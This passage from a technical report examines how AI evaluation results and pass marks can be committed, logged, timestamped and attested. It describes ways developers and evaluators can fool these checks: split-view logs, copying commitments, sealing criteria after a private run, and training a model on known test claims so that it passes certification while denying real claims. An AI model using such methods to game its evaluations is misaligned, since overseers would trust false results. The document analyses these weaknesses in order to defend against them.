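Suppose entry 8 is a second commitment from our evaluator, to a pass mark of 0.80, which the evaluator wants to hide from a regulator. A colluding log operator prepares another version of the log, in which entry 8 is filler with the hash 225. The operator gives the regulator a checkpoint with the root 578 and gives everyone else one with the root 573. In this attack, called a split view, both groups can request inclusion and consistency proofs, and every proof passes. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can defeat their audits this way, and conclude that users must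 treat each log as a trusted third party unless they have some further defence.

The operator has to maintain a split view permanently. No valid consistency proof exists between checkpoints from the two versions, so the operator can't merge them, and it must make sure that the regulator never sees anyone else's checkpoint. Anyone who obtains both checkpoints can prove that the operator signed two different roots for a log of eight entries.

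### Comparing, witnessing and monitoring

The simplest defence against a split view is to compare checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach require everyone who adds an event to pass the resulting signed hash to auditors immediately, before the logger can persuade them to help change the event. One honest auditor is enough, provided it receives the signed hashes. The operator could also print its checkpoints in a newspaper, as Surety does with its timestamp chain. But a regulator that gets checkpoints only from the operator and never compares them with anyone else's will not detect a split.

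Witnesses do the comparing in advance. A witness is an independent party that works as follows:

1. It stores the last checkpoint that it accepted.
2. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two.
3. If the proof passes, the witness countersigns the new checkpoint and stores it.
4. If the proof fails, it refuses to sign.

The verifier then accepts only checkpoints countersigned by enough of the witnesses it chose beforehand. An honest witness never signs both versions of a split log, but it may unknowingly sign one. If the verifiers all accept any two signatures out of five, the operator can show one version to two honest witnesses and the other version to two more. If they require k signatures out of n, a split succeeds only when at least 2k − n witnesses sign both versions. If they require four out of five, the operator would need three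 dishonest witnesses.

New systems are starting to include witnesses in their design. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), an IETF draft for a new kind of website certificate, puts the countersignatures of these outside checkers in the certificate itself.

A witness checks hashes and doesn't need to read the entries. A monitor downloads new entries and looks for a particular name. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the usual purpose, which is to alert a software package's author when an entry they didn't make appears under their identity. Such an entry suggests that someone has taken over their release process. Trail of Bits warns that a log is much less useful if nobody monitors it.

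A verifier of AI evaluations could use the same software to watch the evaluator instead of protecting it. The monitor would list every commitment under the evaluator's name, including any the evaluator never mentions again.

A monitor has to read the whole log to be sure the list is complete. Crosby and Wallach avoided this by attaching a flag to every hash in the tree. The flag shows whether any entry below that hash belongs to, for example, a particular evaluator, and the hashes higher up cover the flags too. If only entry 3 is the evaluator's, the three hashes in its inclusion proof, each with a flag meaning "none here", would show that the evaluator has no other entry among the eight. The designers have to choose the flags when they create the log, and auditors have to check that the operator sets them correctly.

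### How Certificate Transparency logs have failed

The logs for website certificates have run for more than a decade, and outsiders have caught many faults in them. According to the timeline on the Certificate Transparency website, it emerged in May 2016 that Izenpe, a Spanish certification authority, had also used its public log's signing key for testing. This accidentally created a split view, and Izenpe lost its place as a log operator.

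A smaller error ended DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) reports that Google's monitoring detected a problem on 30 June 2021 and that other observers reported it too. One bit had flipped in the hash of a single entry, when the log held more than 65 million entries. DigiCert couldn't repair the log, because it would have needed to find an entry that produced the damaged hash, and substituting the right hash would have changed roots it had already signed. This is reassuring in one way, because a dishonest operator trying to alter an old entry would have faced the same obstacle.

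Operators can also recover damaged data from independent copies of a log. *Oak 2022* (2022), an incident report on a log run by the certification authority Let's Encrypt, reports that a scan found 3,483 entries that appeared to be out of order. Comparing them with Google's mirror of the log showed that 370 were corrupted, and the mirror had the correct data for all 370.

Ayer, who runs the monitor Cert Spotter and has watched Certificate Transparency logs for nine years, counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025 in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, 16 of them fatal to the log. In the most common failure, which occurred six times, a log signed a promise to include a certificate and never included it. Logs make these promises because they may return a signed timestamp before adding the entry. In four other cases, a log signed checkpoints that were inconsistent with each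 other.

Mistakes in software design caused most of the failures. Ayer attributes two to cosmic rays and one to a security breach, and lists none as deliberate cheating by an operator. The record is therefore good evidence that monitors notice accidents visible to anyone looking at the log, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a split view that a careful operator showed only to one regulator.

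According to *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, Google's Chrome browser treats nearly every log incident as though the operator had misbehaved on purpose, and it requires signed timestamps from several logs so that one failure isn't catastrophic. In *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced another retirement after unrecoverable errors. An evaluator can take the same precaution as Chrome by entering each commitment in two logs with different operators.

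### Rekor

The log most readily available to evaluators is Rekor, which belongs to Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. The overview in Sigstore's *Rekor* documentation gives a 99.5% availability target for the public log and describes ready-made software for auditing it. Sigstore lists several large software distributors among its users, and NVIDIA's catalogue of AI models has used it to sign models since July 2025. Signing a model is different from recording how it did on a test, but the steps for an evaluator would be much the same:

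1. The evaluator signs its commitment with Sigstore's software, either with its own key or through a short-lived certificate that names an identity such as an email address.
2. The software sends Rekor the file's digest, the signature, and the key or certificate.
3. Rekor adds the entry and returns its position with an inclusion proof and a checkpoint.
4. The evaluator stores all of this with the record and the salt.

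The file itself stays with the evaluator, but everyone can see the digest and the identity, and nobody can withdraw them later.

Version 1 of Rekor signs a statement of when it accepted an entry. Version 2 does not, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the announcement of version 2's general release, states that Sigstore's software instead gets a signed timestamp from a separate authority. Sigstore runs a public one, and users can choose another. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, a guide to how the company signs its AICR software, AICR will not sign to a version 2 log unless a timestamp authority is also configured, because nobody could verify the result without a trusted time.

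This separation can help a suspicious verifier, because one organisation no longer has to vouch for both the entry and its time, but only if the evaluator uses an authority other than Sigstore's. The verifier should also check what the authority stamped. In Sigstore's design, the token covers the signature, not the log entry. An evaluator with its own key could therefore sign and timestamp three commitments in February, wait for the score in April, and enter only the convenient one, with a token that correctly gives a February date. Dating the entry itself requires a timestamp for a checkpoint that covers it.

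Sigstore intended to make version 2 the default but later announced that its public service will keep version 1 as the default for the foreseeable future. Version 2 requires changes to users' software, as will the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures. Version 2 runs in production for users who opt in.

| | Rekor v1 | Rekor v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Status on the public service | default | available by choice |
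| Who vouches for the time | the log | a separate timestamp authority |
| Log address | one for all years | a new log with its own address each year |
| Searching for an identity | a best-effort index with gaps | no index, but fast bulk downloads |
| Witnesses | outside software can audit the log | part of the design |

The entry on witnesses is uncertain because Sigstore promised at the release of version 2 that witnessing would follow "soon", while NVIDIA lists it as a property the log already has. A verifier can check whether a particular record was witnessed by looking for the countersignatures on its checkpoint.

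Counting one identity's entries is difficult on version 1. NVIDIA wanted to watch for entries under its release identity that did not come from a release. That identity has no email address or fixed key, so NVIDIA could not look it up in version 1's index and had to scan the whole log. The scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. On version 2, a monitor downloads entries in bundles of 256, which makes the scan roughly a hundred times faster, so a single worker can keep up with the log.

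An evaluator who wants others to be able to count its entries can announce one fixed public key in advance, since version 1 can look up entries by key. Sigstore also offers researchers a searchable copy of the public log. Neither search comes with a proof that it found every entry. Sigstore plans a separate search service for version 2 with an index that users can verify. Until that service exists, a verifier who needs a complete count on version 2 has to download the log for every year the count covers.

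The evaluator also has to store its own inclusion proofs. Version 2 returns a proof when it accepts an entry, usually after a few seconds, and Sigstore advises users to keep it with the signed file rather than fetch it from the log later.

### SCITT

Rekor grew out of software signing, and its entries have a format of their own. A newer standard from the IETF, the body behind many internet standards, describes how logs for any kind of signed statement could work together. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, call the design SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Applied to an evaluation, it would work like this:

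1. The evaluator signs a statement about a model, such as a commitment to a pass mark, and labels it with an identifier for that model.
2. It submits the statement to a transparency service, which runs a log.
3. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, a set of conditions for entry.
4. If the statement qualifies, the service adds it to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof that anyone can check offline.

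The evaluator may encrypt the statement, because the service only needs to read the information attached to it. The evaluator may also register the same statement with several services. A verifier can use the identifier to gather everything that different evaluators have registered about one model.

SCITT's registration policy may give it an advantage over a general-purpose log. A service for AI evaluations could, for example, reject any result that doesn't cite an earlier entry containing the test's criteria. Evaluators would then have to register the criteria before the result, but the service couldn't detect whether they had already seen the score when they registered the criteria.

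SCITT doesn't remove the risk of a split view, which Birkholz and colleagues call equivocation. Every service's receipts must contain inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. A verifier is better off choosing a service that also provides consistency proofs.

The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, which is the first level of its standards track. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* is only Experimental. Birkholz and colleagues take their examples from software and expect uses in other fields, but they don't discuss AI evaluations. The document doesn't specify how people would learn that someone has registered a new statement. It is only a design, so an evaluator needs somebody to run a log that follows it.

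### What a log adds to a timestamp

An evaluator could commit to pass marks of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 before the test and open only the 0.85 commitment afterwards. If it only had the commitments timestamped, it can delete the other two timestamp tokens without anyone knowing. Entering all three in a log under one identity lets a verifier count the entries and ask what the two unopened ones contain.

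A log also fixes the order of its entries without relying on a clock. In the eight-entry example, anyone who holds the six-entry checkpoint can show that entry 3 was added before entry 8. The checkpoint doesn't give a trustworthy date by itself, so the evaluator still needs a timestamp.

A log can contain false entries. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user can insert garbage, and aim only to stop anyone from hiding or changing it afterwards. Birkholz and colleagues similarly write that transparency doesn't prevent dishonest issuers "but it holds them accountable".

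The evaluator also decides what to enter. It could log the 0.85 commitment under its own name and the other two under a new email address, or keep all three to itself until it knows the score. Certificate Transparency counters selective logging by letting browsers reject certificates that lack signed timestamps from logs, so certification authorities have a strong reason to log every certificate they want people to use. Nothing comparable happens to an unlogged AI evaluation. A regulator or customer could similarly refuse results whose criteria weren't logged in advance, but an evaluator could still test the model privately before logging anything.

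## Who made the record, and which model it describes

A timestamp on a hash doesn't show whose hash it is, because anyone who has the hash can send it to an RFC 3161 authority. Suppose a laboratory posts the hash for a record on its website on Monday but waits until Tuesday to have it timestamped. A rival can copy the hash on Monday afternoon, have it timestamped at once, and hold an earlier token for the record than the laboratory does.

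### Taking over someone else's record

Signatures don't settle the matter either, because a signature is usually a separate string attached to a file. Suppose the laboratory signs its report on a model and shows it to a few people before publication. A rival who gets a copy can do the following:

1. Delete the laboratory's signature.
2. Sign the same file with its own key.
3. Have the new signature timestamped and publish the report first.

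The rival's and the laboratory's signatures are both valid, so a verifier can tell which came first only from the dates. Even if the rival can't read the report, it can take the sealed commitment, remove the laboratory's signature, and add its own.

The rival can also copy a commitment and wait:

1. The laboratory publishes c, a salted hash of the score it measured.
2. The rival publishes the same c under its own name.
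3. The laboratory opens c, which reveals a score of 0.87 and the salt.
4. The rival publishes the same score and salt, and its opening passes the check.

The rival now seems to have measured 0.87 independently. Hiding and binding both held, since nobody could read the score early and nobody opened c to a second message. A verifier who sees both copies should be suspicious, because two honest evaluators using random salts would practically never produce the same digest. But the verifier might see only one copy, or not know which came first.

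The laboratory can fix this by putting its identity in the sealed message, for example `{"evaluator":"Lab A","score":0.87}`. The rival can still copy the commitment, but the copy opens to a record that names Lab A. The verifier has to check that this name matches the party that published the commitment. A public key is better than a typed name because the laboratory can prove that it holds the matching private key.

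Including the laboratory's identity in the commitment protects a sealed record better than a readable one. A rival who can read the report can replace the name, hash the new version and sign it. The laboratory should therefore publish a commitment that contains its identity, and have it timestamped, before showing the report to anyone.

### Non-malleable commitments

Putting a name in the message only helps if nobody can alter a sealed message without opening it, and Pedersen commitments let a rival do this. In the earlier toy example, with the prime 23, g = 2 and h = 3, the evaluator sealed a score of 4 with r = 2 and published c = 6. A rival who can't see the score can still beat it by multiplying 6 by g and publishing 12. When the evaluator reveals 4 and 2, the rival opens its own commitment as a score of 5 with the same r, because 2^5 × 3^2 = 288, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided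 by 23. If the message is a number that encodes both a name and a score, the rival can change the name in the same way, by adding the difference between the two names.

A non-malleable commitment rules this out. For any relation between two messages, such as m′ = m + 1, seeing the commitment to m must give a rival almost no advantage in producing a different commitment to a related m′. Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor introduced the idea in 1991. The definition cannot cover exact copies, because anyone can republish c, so an evaluator needs to use a non-malleable scheme and also include its own identity in the message.

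A hash function that behaves like a random function gives a non-malleable commitment. SHA-256 differs from a random function in that it allows length extension. It processes its input in 64-byte blocks, and the digest is its internal state after the last block, so anyone with the digest can continue hashing from there. In the running example, the salt and the record take up 60 bytes, and SHA-256 adds 68 bytes of padding. A rival who knows only c and the combined length of the salt and record can compute the digest of the salt, the record, the padding and any text it wants to add, such as its own name. After the evaluator opens c, the rival can open the extended version. A strict record format prevents this, because it rejects a record with 68 bytes of padding in the middle. SHA-3 and BLAKE2 don't have this weakness.

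### Copied scores in the Bittensor network

Bittensor is a blockchain network on which people earn its currency for AI work. Participants called miners run the models, and others called validators score them. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes it as the largest decentralised AI project by market value, at around $2.12 billion. The network consists of "subnets", each a market for one kind of work. It takes the median of the validators' scores, weighted by how much currency each validator has staked, and pays validators more the closer their scores are to that median.

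Because the scores were public, a validator could earn this money without testing anything. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers waited for the other validators' scores, calculated the weighted median and submitted that. An honest validator sometimes disagrees with the others, so the copiers matched the consensus better than any single honest validator and earned more per unit of stake. Lui and Sun suggest discouraging copying by tying more of a validator's pay to its agreement with the consensus. As long as the scores are public, this could well encourage copying instead, because copiers agree with the consensus most.

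A commit-reveal scheme was the remedy that Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) proposed. Opentensor is the organisation behind the network.

1. Before a first deadline, each validator commits to its scores with a BLAKE2 hash, a random value and its own digital signature.
2. Before a second deadline, it reveals the scores and the random value.
3. If the reveal is missing or doesn't match, the network keeps the validator's previous scores.

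The signature ties each commitment to one validator, so another validator can't reuse it. The random value is a salt, so a copier can't spot repeated scores by comparing new commitments with old ones. Copiers therefore have to use scores from an earlier round.

Opentensor tested the idea in a simulation based on about two days of real scores from 30 subnets. It added an artificial copier with 5% of the stake on each subnet and varied how long the scores stayed hidden. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay pushed the copier's return below that of the median validator. The delay needed ranged from 1.2 hours on five subnets to 22.8 hours on two. On the other ten subnets, even a delay of about a day was not enough.

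A copier may keep copying even if it earns less than the median. By default, validators take 18% of the return on stake that others entrust to them, so a copier who instead entrusted its stake to an honest validator would keep 82% of the median return. The simulated copier earned more than that on every subnet, and on five of them it earned about 95% of the median even with a long delay. Opentensor therefore expected copiers to remain.

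According to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, a guide updated in August 2026, the first deployed versions also relied on validators to reveal their own scores. A validator could wait for the others and withhold a reveal that would hurt it. The current version uses time-lock encryption. A public service called drand issues an unpredictable value at fixed times, and the value for a given round provides the key to the scores. The network then decrypts them automatically, so the validator can't withhold them.

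Anyone can see the encrypted scores before they are decrypted. The query in Bittensor's *timelocked-weight-commits* lists each ciphertext with the key of the validator that submitted it. Bittensor's *commit-weights* describes each submission as a signed transaction, but a copier could submit someone else's ciphertext in a transaction it signs itself. A scheme like this therefore needs to encrypt the validator's identity together with the scores and check that identity after decryption.

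It is hard to say how well the remedy works in practice. Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* describes it as on by default for new subnets, while the August guide lists it as off. The default delay is one scoring round, or about 72 minutes. In the 2024 simulation, that was long enough on only five of the 30 subnets, though the network has since changed its reward rules. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes a staking company as saying that the gap in returns between copiers and other validators is now "negligible". The company has an interest in saying so, and no independent measurement supports it. Even if the claim is true, copiers earn about as much as honest validators for less work.

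Hiding the scores also works only if they change before the reveal. If miners perform about the same every day, old scores are still accurate enough to copy. This limits what evaluators can borrow from the scheme, since an unchanged model's true score on a fixed test doesn't change. Two laboratories that measure the same model should both seal their scores before either reveals one, because a copier needs only the first published score.

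### Signing before or after the timestamp

An evaluator that wants to prove both authorship and date can sign the record and have the signature timestamped, or have the record timestamped and then sign the record and the timestamp token together.

| Order | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, then timestamp | the key had signed the record by the stamped time | how long before that time |
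| Timestamp, then sign | the record existed by the stamped time, and the signature came later | how much later, and who had the record when the authority stamped it |

Signing the record before timestamping it is usually better for proving authorship. If someone steals the evaluator's key in June, a timestamp token from February shows that the evaluator's signature is older than the theft. A rival who replaces the signature with its own can only get a later token. If the evaluator timestamps first, anyone who obtains the record and its token can sign the two together years later, and the result will still carry a genuine February date.

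*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) uses the second order in a design for agencies that score funding applications with an AI model. The design puts an RFC 3161 token into a bundle of evidence and then signs the bundle inside secure hardware. Bicakci's list of checks includes confirming that the timestamp is earlier than any dispute over the score. The token alone can't show that the finished bundle is earlier than the dispute, because the signature could have been added at any later time. The design also writes each bundle to a tamper-evident log, and an outside timestamp on a checkpoint that covers the bundle would set a latest possible time for the finished bundle.

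An evaluator can also timestamp both before and after signing. It gets a timestamp token for the record, signs the record and token together, and then gets a second token for the signature. This shows that the signature was made between the times in the two tokens.

### What a Sigstore identity proves

To show whose key signed a record, Sigstore connects keys to online accounts with certificates that last ten minutes:

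1. The evaluator's software generates a new pair of keys.
2. The evaluator logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a signed statement of the account's identity.
3. Sigstore's certification authority checks this statement and checks that the software holds the private key. It then issues a certificate that links the public key to the account, usually by its email address.
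4. The software signs the record, obtains proof of the time and deletes the private key.

The evaluator has no long-term key to protect or lose. The verifier checks that the signature was made within those ten minutes, so the timestamp has to cover the signature. Someone who recovered the deleted key a week later couldn't use it to sign a record that passes this check.

The certificate shows that someone could log in to the account. That person might be the researcher who ran the test, a colleague, or an intruder with a stolen password. The account provider could also issue a false statement, or Sigstore could issue a false certificate. A certificate can instead name an automated job in a public code repository, which gives the verifier more evidence because they can read the job's instructions.

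A signature doesn't show who ran the test. A developer can run a test in-house and pay an independent laboratory to sign the report, and the laboratory's signature will still be genuine. The laboratory can't later deny that its key signed the report, though.

### From a signed score to a model

Even if the right laboratory signs a score of 0.87, the signature doesn't show which model got that score. The usual first step is to put a hash of the model in the record. A large model consists of several files, so model-signing software typically hashes each one and signs a list of the hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that their files match the record.

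A digest of a model's files is strong evidence of which model was tested if the files are public, because the verifier can run the test again. If customers can reach the model only over the internet, outsiders have no files to hash. The digest also leaves out the hidden instructions, tools and settings around the files.

In both cases, the evaluator could run one model and record the digest of another. The digest identifies a file, but it doesn't prove that the file produced the 200 replies. Proving that requires evidence from the computation itself.

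### Running the test in secure hardware

Some processors can set up a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is an isolated area whose memory the computer's owner can't read or change. The chip hashes the software loaded into the enclave and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract. A verifier can check this signed statement, called an attestation, from anywhere.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this for AI safety tests in which the developer won't share its model and the auditor won't share its questions:

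1. The enclave starts from a public software image and generates a pair of keys. Its attestation covers both the image and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts its model with the enclave's key, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the software.
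4. It outputs one overall result, with an attestation that covers the result and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
5. The attestation goes into a transparency log.

The company can later serve customers from a second enclave, which loads a model only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with an attestation, so a customer can tell whether the tested model produced it.

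Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests. They used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to save memory.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same four cores | Graphics processor, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
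| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

If each of the 200 questions in our example took 500 tokens, the test would cost $5.80 and take 15 hours in the enclave, compared with 12 cents and about eight minutes on the graphics processor. The paper gives the overhead over graphics processors as 21.7 times, which matches its figures for the ordinary processor without the enclave. With the enclave, the same figures give about 48 times. Most of the extra cost comes from doing without a graphics processor, since the enclave only roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as five times on graphics processors with built-in enclaves, but they didn't test this.

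Compressing the model also changes its hash, and probably accounts for part of the lower accuracy. An attested score for the compressed version is therefore not a score for the original. The design optionally lets an enclave compress the model and attest to the hashes of both versions. This proves that the compressed version came from the original, but not that they perform equally well.

The verifier has to trust the company that made the hardware. In the prototype this was Amazon, which also owned the computers. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the test on hardware from several makers lets each verifier choose which attestation to believe, but it also makes leaks more likely, because breaking into one enclave is enough to expose the model and the questions.

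Bicakci's grant-evaluation design applies the same technique to individual decisions. Its bundle contains hashes of the original application, a cleaned-up version without hidden text, the model's full input and its output. The attestation covers the model, scoring rubric and prompt wording. When the agency adopts its policy, it also publishes a signed list of the approved hashes in a transparency log, so it can't decide afterwards which model was the right one. AI evaluators could usefully publish a similar list, since it would commit them to a whole configuration as well as a pass mark.

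The agency cleans each application outside the enclave, on its own computers. A dishonest agency could drop a paragraph at that stage and attest to the shortened application, and an auditor would have to repeat the cleaning to notice. Bicakci also stresses that attestation does not show whether the model is any good, the rubric is sensible or the training data was biased. The design has no prototype or measured costs yet.

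### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. For an evaluation, the developer publishes a commitment c to its model h, sealed with the random value r. Given test questions S and a maximum error rate t, it then proves that it knows an h and an r for which

c = Commit(h; r) and (wrong answers by h on S) / (number of questions in S) ≤ t

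The verifier learns only that the committed model passed. Each customer can later receive a similar proof that the same model produced a particular reply. The security depends on mathematics, not on a chip maker's honesty.

The obstacle is the amount of computation the technique requires. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than theirs, and Bicakci considers it too computationally demanding for language models with tens of billions of parameters. Both are judgements about other people's systems, not measurements. The work also typically grows with the number of test questions, so proving the result of a larger, more reliable test takes more computation.

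### When the developer knows the questions first

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, from July 2026, describes how a company can produce a valid proof of this kind for a bad model. In the paper's example, an insurer uses a model to approve or deny claims and saves money by denying them. To check that the model is accurate, an auditor sends the insurer test claims. The insurer then commits to a model and proves that model's accuracy on those claims.

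The insurer has seen the test claims before committing, so it can build its training data around them. Suppose claims differed only in amount and the test included a $500 claim that the insurer should approve. The insurer puts this claim in the training data with the right answer, then adds claims for $499 and $501 marked "deny". It does the same for every other test claim. A decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, learns to approve claims within 50 cents of $500 and deny those just outside that range. The tree gets every test claim right and denies nearly all other claims.

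The insurer doesn't have to fake any calculations. It could even prove that it trained the model correctly on the committed data, because the manipulation is in the data itself. In experiments on six public datasets, the researchers built trees that scored over 99% on the test data and, in one case, under 30% on fresh data from the same source. A similar attack made models look almost perfectly fair in the test, though they treated men and women in opposite ways afterwards. The attack was effective even when the attacker knew only a small part of the test data. Common statistical comparisons of the training and test data didn't expose it, since the attacker can add more copies of the test cases until the two sets look alike.

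Six of the nine earlier certification schemes in the paper's review are at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, this finding is conditional, because their descriptions leave unclear when the developer sees the test data but suggest using public datasets. The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but it proves a score on one set of questions, and readers take that score as a claim about the model in general.

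The proposed remedy is to change the order:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws fresh questions at random and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves the committed model's score on those questions.

The model can't depend on the questions now, so ordinary statistics apply. Let the auditor accept an observed error rate of up to t + δ, where δ is a margin for luck. The chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ, or of failing one whose true rate is at most t, is no more than

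2e^(−2nδ²)

for n questions. With 10,000 questions and a margin of 0.02, this is below one in a thousand. With only 200 questions, the margin for the same confidence is about 0.14. A model that scores 0.85 or better would then be almost certain to have a true accuracy above 0.71. The formula is cautious, and an exact calculation gives about 0.75.

The developer sees the fresh questions during the proof, so the auditor can't safely use them again. A public benchmark can't supply fresh questions. The enclave design never shows the developer the questions, so it could reuse a secret set, although its prototype used public tests. Fresh questions also don't protect certificates of privacy. A developer can put many copies of one person's record in the training data, which defeats a privacy method that adds just enough noise to hide a single copy.

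The strongest evidence for these attacks concerns decision trees. The experiments on neural networks are preliminary, and the paper doesn't measure how far a large language model could separate its behaviour on the test from its behaviour elsewhere. But where fresh questions are available, withholding them until the developer has committed to a model takes little effort, so there is no good reason to reveal them earlier.

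The remedy relies on an honest auditor to draw the questions. A developer that evaluates its own model can choose the questions in private, train the model on them, commit to the model, and only then announce the draw.

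## Showing that the test ran after its criteria were fixed

An evaluator can use Cüneyt Öztürk's PRML, the open file format behind falsify, to fix its criteria before a test. A PRML file is a short text with nine required fields. It records the metric, the pass mark, the hash of the test data, the seed, and whether the score has to be above or below the mark.

With the commands in the documentation for falsify, the running example would go like this:

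1. `falsify init` creates the file and fills in a claim ID, the current time and the SHA-256 digest of the test data.
2. `falsify lock` puts the file into its canonical form, hashes it and saves the digest next to it.
3. `falsify anchor` sends the file to a public registry and saves a receipt, which contains an RFC 3161 timestamp token and an entry in the Rekor log.
4. The evaluator runs the test with any software it likes.
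5. `falsify verify` takes the score and gives one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | When the evaluator gets it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| PASS | the file matches its digest and the score meets the mark | 0.87 against 0.85 |
| FAIL | the file matches its digest and the score misses the mark | 0.84 against 0.85 |
| TAMPERED | the file no longer matches its digest | someone lowered the mark to 0.80 |

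Each verdict comes with its own numeric code, so a company can program its release system to stop on a FAIL or a TAMPERED.

The evaluator types the score into the last command, and the software doesn't read the model's replies. *falsify-inspect* (Öztürk, 2026) describes an add-on for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect that reads the score from the evaluation log instead, but the evaluator controls the log too. The TAMPERED verdict doesn't catch re-sealing, which only the receipt from step 3 would expose.

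### What a PRML receipt proves

Anyone can check a receipt offline, without trusting the registry. The software then prints the time by which the file existed, with warnings that this "does not show that the run happened after that time" and that the receipt doesn't show that any reported result is true.

The token and the log entry both come from Sigstore, so neither independently confirms the other's date. A token from an unrelated authority or an OpenTimestamps proof would provide independent confirmation with little extra work.

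The project tried the method on SynthID-Text, an open-source watermark that lets software recognise AI-written text. On 11 October 2026, the project fixed six pass marks for a test of the watermark's robustness, hashed them and had them timestamped. The watermark met the marks in 8 of 12 outcomes. The project published every output, so a sceptic can recalculate the scores.

According to falsify, the timestamp came before the main run started. The timestamp is good evidence for the date of the pass marks, but only the project's own statement supports the date of the run. The four failures are weak evidence that the statement is true, because somebody who chose the marks after seeing the results would probably have chosen marks that the watermark met. But the project doesn't sell the watermark, so the failures did it little harm. The phrase "main run" also doesn't rule out earlier trial runs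 that could have guided the choice of marks.

### A run on Monday and a seal on Tuesday

An evaluator can get a PASS and a valid receipt for a pass mark that it chose after seeing the score:

| Day | What the evaluator does | What it tells the public | What a verifier can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | runs the test in private and gets 0.87 | nothing | nothing |
| Tuesday | seals a pass mark of 0.85 | "We have fixed our criteria" | the pass mark existed by Tuesday |
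| Wednesday | changes the dates in the log and publishes it | "We ran the test this morning" | the log existed by Wednesday, and its score meets the mark |

If the model had scored 0.82 on Monday, the evaluator would have sealed a pass threshold of 0.80 on Tuesday, and every signature, timestamp and log entry would be just as valid.

Scientists can use the same trick. In *How to Crack Pre-registration* (2018), the psychologist Yuki Yamada described researchers who finish an experiment, register a plan that fits the results, and then present the study as pre-registered. Yamada called this PARKing, for "pre-registering after the results are known".

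A public registry can't show that a test ran after its criteria were fixed, because it dates the plan and not the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, has a plan registered on the Open Science Framework and reports that the plan's timestamp is earlier than the date the manuscript went online. That order would be the same if the researchers had written the plan after finishing the analysis. Nothing suggests that they did, and the paper lists its departures from the plan. But the audited papers had already been published, so even accurate timestamps couldn't show that the researchers hadn't looked at them before writing the plan.

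### Not-before evidence

To expose the Monday run, a verifier needs proof that the run happened after a certain time. A photograph of someone holding today's newspaper, for example, can't have been taken last week. The digital equivalent of the newspaper is a value nobody could have predicted. It can come from a randomness beacon (a public service that issues random values at fixed times) or from a blockchain, where nobody knows a block's hash until a miner finds the block.

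If a record contains a beacon value, it was completed after that value appeared, since the chance of guessing 256 random bits in advance is negligible. A timestamp on the record gives the latest time it could have been completed. A record that contains a beacon value from 10:00 and has a timestamp of 11:00 must have been completed in the hour between them.

For a sealed pass mark, the value has to appear after the seal and before the run. Suppose a timestamp token proves that the seal existed by 09:00:01, and the evaluator uses the beacon value from 10:00. If the run really depended on that value, then

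seal ≤ 09:00:01 < 10:00 ≤ run

and the pass mark came first. A beacon value from 08:00 would be useless here, because the evaluator could have run the test at 08:15 and sealed the mark at 09:00.

With a Bitcoin block, the verifier should leave a wider gap between the seal and the block, because the block's marked time can be about two hours later than the actual time. A block marked 10:00 may have existed at 08:00, before the seal. It is safer to use a block marked later than 11:00 or to wait for more blocks.

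### Getting the value into the run

The evaluator could take Monday's log, paste in Tuesday's beacon value, and hash the file again. The new file would date from Tuesday or later, but the 200 replies in it would still be from Monday. The beacon value is evidence of when the test ran only if the evaluator couldn't have obtained the replies without it.

| Where the value goes | What the evaluator can do with Monday's replies |
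|---|---|
| a field in the log | keep all of them |
| a line at the top of each prompt | keep all of them and edit the prompts in the log |
| the seed that picks 200 questions from the pool | reuse them only for questions that come up again |
| the content of the questions | nothing |

Adding the value to the prompts is almost as weak as adding it to the log, because the evaluator can insert the new line into Monday's prompts after the fact. If the model's files are public and its replies are repeatable, a verifier could rerun the prompts and might notice different replies, but that isn't possible with most commercial models.

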